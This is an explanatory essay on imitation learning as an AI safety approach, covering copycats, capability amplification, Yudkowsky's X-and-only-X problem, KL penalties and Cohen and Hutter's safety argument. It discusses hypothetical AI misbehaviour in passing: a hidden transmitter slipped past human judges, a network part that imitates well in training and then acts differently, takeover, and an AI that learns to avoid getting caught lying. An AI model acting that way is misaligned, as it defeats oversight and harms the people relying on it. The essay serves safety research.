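Training on people's answers improved imitation more than using a more capable model did. Park and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, the same interviews and survey answers as Opus 5.5. Qwen matched 69.0% of participants' answers, compared with 72.8% for Opus 5.5. After further training on other participants' answers to the same questions, Qwen matched 75.2%, and its answers were more varied and less stereotyped than those of Opus 5.5. The same training with only demographic details reached 62.2%, so the model also needed more information about each individual. Even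 after training, Qwen did not learn to imitate people in the economic games, where it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone.

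## An AI that only does what its user would do

Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that act in the world by doing whatever a trusted person would do in their place. They hope such a system would never do anything the person would refuse to do. Yudkowsky made his 2018 claim while discussing a plan of this kind. If surpassing people is easier than imitating them exactly, developers will be able to build dangerous AI before they can build a trustworthy imitation.

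### The copycat

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano called the simplest system of this kind a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Most goal-directed systems instead compare many possible actions and choose the one with the highest predicted score. If someone asked such a system to increase their savings and fraud paid best, it might commit fraud, whereas a copycat would do so only if its user would.

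Christiano thought this ruled out most catastrophes in an unusually simple way, since an AI that imitates its user won't plot to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Imitation-based agent*, credited the idea to Christiano and added that it has a practical advantage, because developers can define "what this person would do" with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on examples of the right output.

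Christiano also answered three objections. The first is that a user is not in the same situation as a robot, which sees through cameras and moves on wheels. He suggested that the user operate the robot by remote control while the AI learns to predict the user's commands from the sensor readings. The second is that some tasks are too hard for a person to do this way. He suggested that the person could get help from an AI that handles the basic movements, and another AI could then imitate the two of them together. The third is that predicting how someone would solve a problem seems a roundabout way to solve it. He replied that the predictor can use ordinary methods as tools, such as a planning algorithm that helps work out which plan the user would choose.

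### Capability amplification

A copycat that imitates an unaided person can do little that the person can't, except work faster or in many copies at once. Capability amplification tries to remove this limit by repeatedly imitating a person who has help:

1. Developers train a model to imitate a person who spends at most a day on each question.
2. They give the person harder questions and several copies of the model. The person splits each question into parts, hands the parts to the copies and combines their answers.
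3. They train a new model to imitate the whole team, so that it can produce by itself the kind of answer the team would give.
4. They replace the helpers with copies of the new model and repeat the process.

Christiano compared this to AlphaGo, with the team in the place of the search.

Suppose the person always has ten helpers, and each helper does as well as the team it learned from. Suppose also that each day of work has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that spoils the final answer if nobody catches it.

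| Round | Days of work behind each answer | Chance that the answer is spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 111 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 67% |

By round 6, each answer would draw on more than a million days of work, or about 3,000 years. The last column is pessimistic, because the person who combines the answers would catch some errors. But it shows why an imitation that is almost right may not be good enough when developers build further imitations on top of it.

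Yudkowsky doubted that such a team could do advanced work without losing the benefit of its members' good intentions. He imagined helpers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the end of the day, and then stop. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method for training neural networks. They could carry out the steps of a program that invents it, but then nobody in the team would understand what the program was doing, and their good intentions would have no influence on it.

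He also thought the comparison with AlphaGo was misleading. The rules of Go determine who won, so training can correct a network that has learned a bad strategy. In capability amplification, the only check is the judgement of the people and models in the team.

Christiano replied that he was not assuming that a system of trustworthy parts is trustworthy. In his view, an AI becomes dangerous because something in its training pushes it towards harmful behaviour. He therefore wanted to start with weak models free of such pressure and combine them without adding any. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and proposed testing this on simple tasks.

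### X and only X

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that exact imitation would solve a problem that most other methods cannot, which he called the X-and-only-X problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can run each candidate, check that it solves the cube and reward it for using few moves. But the winning program might also manipulate the computer's memory to make the machine send out mobile phone signals. The developers have checked that the program does X, solving the cube, but not that it does only X.

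An exact copy of a person avoids the problem because its outputs have only the properties the person's outputs have. If the person would not hide a transmitter in the program, neither would the copy. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be fairly comfortable giving someone like Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back later, and an exact copy of that person would deserve the same trust.

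An imitation that merely satisfies a human judge gives no such assurance. The judge would have to notice the hidden transmitter, and most people reading a program would not. Yudkowsky concluded that if an imitation only has to be good enough that a human can't tell the difference, the guarantee fails for every harmful property a human can't detect. There are many such properties, particularly if the AI is more capable than the judge.

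Rare misbehaviour is also hard to catch. An AI that copies its user perfectly except in one session in a million would have a 99.9% chance of looking flawless to a judge who reads a thousand sessions. Over a billion sessions, it would misbehave about a thousand times.

Whether an inexact copy is dangerous depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky said that he would have considerable confidence in a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points less intelligent, provided that everyone knew for certain that this was the only difference. A judge's inability to tell the copy from the original is weak evidence of how they differ.

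### The dilemma

Yudkowsky therefore saw a problem with either kind of imitation. To learn an exact imitation from behaviour, an AI would have to be able to represent the equivalent of a whole human brain, and he could not see how such an AI could fail to be a superintelligence. Other developers would probably have built less capable but still dangerous systems by then. The people running the project would also need a way to ensure that their superintelligence imitated faithfully, and they could presumably use the same method to make it safe without imitation.

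Developers could accept a looser imitation, which a weaker AI could learn, but they would then need to know how quickly the guarantee provided by exact imitation disappears as the imitation gets worse. Yudkowsky expected that an imitation loose enough to be easy would no longer be very intelligent, or human, or known to be trustworthy. He thought that even copying someone of below-average intelligence for a single day would require a very powerful AI, if the copy had to remain sensible and decent as one of thousands in a strange bureaucracy.

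His argument that exact imitation comes later than surpassing human ability is strong, since AI systems now solve major open problems in mathematics but still don't reproduce how much people's survey answers vary. His claim that the imitator must be superintelligent is weaker, because it holds only if the imitator has to infer how people work from their behavior. The process that trains the imitator need not be superintelligent either, since current training methods are simple programs that adjust numbers to reduce a penalty, without any understanding of people.

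Christiano's plan did not depend on perfect imitation. He wanted to add two safeguards that together would let the imitations make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. One was informed oversight, in which a more capable AI examines a weaker one's internal workings and recognises when the weaker one has chosen an action for the sake of a hidden effect. The other was a set of techniques to find the situations in which a model is likely to behave worst, or to show that there are none. He said that if someone convinced him that either safeguard was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

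This answers the dilemma only by making safety depend on oversight to catch the hidden transmitter, rather than on the copy's resemblance to a trustworthy person.

### Which measure makes the robot fail

Christiano himself objected that a copycat AI unable to match a person exactly may have no sensible way to come close. In his example, a person succeeds quickly at stacking blocks 95% of the time, but a robot can only stack them slowly or fail. How the robot should behave depends on how we measure the difference between its behavior and the person's.

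The table uses the KL divergence in both directions and the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

| Robot's behaviour | Chance of doing the same as the person | KL divergence averaged over the robot's behaviour | KL divergence averaged over the person's behaviour | Total variation distance |
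|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | Infinite | Infinite | 1 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% | 0.25% | Infinite | Infinite | 0.95 |
| Always fails | 5% | 4.3 bits | Infinite | 0.95 |

The 4.3 bits are log₂(1/0.05), the penalty for always doing something the person does 5% of the time. The values are infinite wherever the one whose behaviour we average over does something the other never does. The total variation distance is 0.95 for any failure rate of 5% or more, because the collapse is the only outcome the two share and the person produces it only 5% of the time.

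Constant failure therefore scores best on both the chance of matching the person and the divergence averaged over the robot's behaviour. The total variation distance is lowest, and equal, for all robots that fail at least 5% of the time. The divergence averaged over the person's behaviour cannot be used to rank the robots. Christiano wrote that constant failure would also make the robot hardest to tell from the person, but it only ties with occasional failure. A judge who saw one trial and made the best use of it would be right 97.5% of the time against either robot. The robot that always stacks the blocks does not score better than the others on any measure in the table.

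The example is less artificial than the infinities make it look. Suppose the person stacks the blocks slowly once in a thousand trials, perhaps when tired. The divergence averaged over the robot's behaviour is then finite for every robot, but the robot with the lowest divergence still fails 98% of the time, because the person fails fifty times as often as they stack slowly. If developers also rewarded the robot for succeeding, the reward would have to multiply the odds of stacking slowly rather than failing by 950 to bring the failure rate down to 5%.

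We could solve the problem by ignoring time. If the only outcomes are "stacked" and "collapsed", the robot can match the person exactly by stacking the blocks slowly in 95% of trials. We could also use a measure that counts a slow stack as closer to a quick stack than a collapse is. But someone then has to decide which differences matter, which is much harder for an answer to a medical question than for a pile of blocks. Christiano was mostly thinking of a model that imitates a person with AI helpers, and such a model will sooner or later have to imitate something it can't do.

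He saw maximisation as the sensible fallback. Developers could infer what the person is trying to achieve and have the AI pursue that, or have someone rate how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. Either approach again gives the AI a score to maximise, which imitation was meant to avoid.

The measure that gives an infinite penalty to anything the person never does offers the best protection, because it would stop an AI from launching a cyberattack. It also does the most to make the robot fail, because it stops the robot from stacking blocks slowly.

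### A person the model can represent

An AI that can't represent a person can't copy them exactly, however much data it trains on. For example, the chess model that had no information about the clock would learn only an average of how people play with and without time pressure.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved what an imitator can achieve without this obstacle. They assumed that the imitator has a list, possibly infinite, of models of the person, and that the true model is on it. As the person acts, the imitator raises its confidence in the models that predicted those actions well. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives that action, and uses the remaining probability to ask the person to choose.

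Suppose the player can choose move A, B or C, and two models of the player are still plausible. One gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The imitator takes the lower number for each move, so it plays A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and never C. These add up to 0.8, so it asks the player what to do the other 20% of the time.

The researchers proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is also a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. The imitator needs to ask for help less and less often. In a simulation, it learned to recommend restaurants for a travel agent with three fussy clients. It chose among about half a million possible models of the agent. Over roughly 12,000 recommendations it asked for help about 490 times, and no client left in 20 runs.

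This is close to the guarantee that the copycat seemed to offer, but the list was built to include the simulated agent. No list of models is known to include one that matches a real person. With unlimited computing, the list could include every program, and one of them would match a person's behaviour if a computer could simulate a brain. A neural network of limited size isn't guaranteed to be able to represent that behaviour.

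In an online discussion, one researcher argued that larger networks might not learn to imitate people in the way we would like. Even for a network large enough to contain a brain, the brain would be a very complicated explanation of what people do. Learning methods that favour simple explanations might instead produce a reasoner that works out human behaviour from knowledge about the world, and such a reasoner could have goals of its own. Another participant replied that training has to produce something that also runs quickly, which may favour different solutions. Nobody has settled the question for networks of that size.

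### The case that imitation is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argued that even without such a guarantee, an advanced imitator of humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept extinction. An AI that took control and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people extremely poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. They put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts otherwise, and examined six arguments for the opposite view.

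One argument came from a message Yudkowsky posted in January 2023. He wrote that if an AI can simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning, it must contain the ability to do those things. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of the argument, the reasoner inside the AI discovers that gaining control over people is the best way to achieve its ends.

They replied that human planning is a bit lazy and rarely considers seizing the world's resources, so an AI imitating a human need not simulate a planner that does. They also pointed out that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict a factory manager's emails, an imitator may need to work out which emails would get some computers built. But the computers will be built only if something sends those emails, and simulating the manager's reasoning does not by itself give any part of the AI a reason to send them.

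Both sides may be right. *Playing Dumb* found that a chess model imitating beginners still detects the threats it ignores, so an imitator can contain more ability than it shows. But the model still made the beginners' mistakes, as it was trained to. When an AI sends emails for its user, the danger is that they serve a purpose other than the user's, and Yudkowsky's message gives no reason to expect that.

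Cohen and Hutter also answered an argument they credit to David Krueger, that an AI that prefers simple explanations might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve this goal as a human would", because the first idea is simpler. They replied that a model has to explain all of its training data, and that no human behaviour looks like taking over the world just to be sure of success. In an earlier discussion, Krueger had suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in one leap and pick up the human limits on planning only later, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

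Another worry is that a part of the network with its own goals could imitate people well during training in order to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter argued that such a part's only useful job would be to approve the imitation each time. They wrote that "a rock could do that", so training should gradually replace the part with something simpler. They admitted that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the network.

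An online critic found a gap in the main argument. The fact that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity shows mainly that nobody has had the power to. We have no data on what people would do if they suddenly acquired that power, and some would probably use it to rule everyone else. The critic still thought imitators were probably safe, but only because imitating humans seems unlikely to give an AI such power. Capability amplification weakens this reason because it aims to make imitators far more capable than any person.

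Cohen and Hutter's argument also assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate well in situations unlike those in its training, where the data provide the least evidence of what the person would do. Their argument is most convincing for an AI that does ordinary work in familiar circumstances. It concerns extinction, so it doesn't rule out smaller harms.

### Adding a reward

Almost no developer now uses a model trained only to imitate people. Most add reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty may not keep a very capable AI within the limits of human behaviour, because the original model only estimates what people would do.

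Suppose that people never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. Averaged over what people do, the imitator is only about 0.015 bits from people. Averaged over what the AI does, an AI that always presses the button is about 6.6 bits from the imitator but infinitely far from people. Training keeps the first distance small and the penalty limits the second, but the final AI can still be far from people.

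More generally, for any explanation of how a person behaves, there is another in which the person behaves the same way until some particular event happens, and then does whatever earns the highest score. If the event has never happened, both explanations fit the data equally well. An imitator that favours simple explanations will give the second less weight, halving that weight for every extra bit needed to describe the explanation.

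If the description takes 30 extra bits, the odd explanation gets about a billionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An imitator would hardly ever act on it. But an AI that gains from following it can do so every time the event occurs while departing from the imitator by about 30 bits in total, because log₂ of a billion is about 30. A limit of 30 bits would be small for a system that writes millions of words.

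More training data helps surprisingly little. It rules out odd explanations that depend on events in the data, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compared this to the experience of self-driving car developers, who still encounter new road conditions after collecting enormous amounts of data. When the researchers retrained a language model with reinforcement learning, it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and said that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

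Limiting the total variation distance would be worse, even with a perfect imitation of the person. An AI that had to stay within a distance of 0.01 could behave exactly like the person 99% of the time and do the most harmful thing available the other 1%. The researchers proposed using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure and gives an action no probability unless it is confident that the person might take it. No one yet has a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

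### Imitation as the source of good behaviour

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agreed that imitation is the safer way to make an AI capable, but argued that it can't lead to superintelligence. In his view, AI systems accomplish difficult things either by copying skilled people, which gives them roughly human behaviour, including human restraint, or by searching for whatever actions achieve a goal. He thinks searching makes an AI ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent this. For example, an AI punished for lying learns to avoid getting caught.

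Byrnes expected companies to eventually build AI that goes far beyond human knowledge, because it would be so valuable, and he thought they would have to rely on search to do it. His conclusion is pessimistic, but he rejected Yudkowsky's 2023 argument that learning to predict people can itself lead to dangerous abilities.

Byrnes argued in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, also from 2026, that current language models still owe most of their abilities to imitation. He measured each kind of training by how many times it doubles a model's chance of completing a task. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance from almost zero to 0.1%, which takes about 322 doublings, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%, which takes about 10.

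He cited Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which was trained without reinforcement learning and behaved badly, but in a very human way. He thought that newer models' misbehaviour looked more like the relentless pursuit of a score, and that more reinforcement learning would weaken the decency they had picked up from people.

Readers reasonably objected to the counting. Most of what a model learns by imitation is facts unrelated to its goals, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, so a few doublings could change what matters most. One reader added that human writing contains sociopaths' notebooks and stories about strange aliens as well as decent behaviour, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of unpleasant material to amplify. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view, and agreed that he couldn't say from first principles how fast the decency would disappear.

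### Copying someone who learns

An exact copy of a person would also have to change as the person does. *Against mimicry* treats the user as someone with fixed habits, but over a year a scientist may learn a new field and do things nobody has seen them do before. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* relies on this ability to learn. It proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster as technology improves, which would give people a trustworthy and, in effect, superhuman AI safety researcher.

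Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that this isn't feasible. People learn by changing the connections in their brains, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. A model might imitate a student before a course and the same student after it, but Byrnes doubted that it could imitate the learning in between if the subject was missing from its training data. He proposed testing this by removing all material on linear algebra from a model's training text, then giving it textbooks on the subject to read after training. He predicted that the model would fail to build on the textbooks' ideas because it would have to work out the whole subject again for each word it produced.

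Another researcher replied that a model can write notes to itself, and that a good explanation written at one step can make the next step easier. Nobody had run the experiment. Models have since produced new mathematics, but that doesn't settle the question, because their training had covered the relevant subjects.

Developers could let the model keep updating its weights as it works, but they would then need a way to choose which changes to keep. If they use a score, the model gradually stops being an imitation. In an online debate about using human imitations for safety research, one critic gave the example of a program that learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are kind to the ghosts. If the program then keeps learning from its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.
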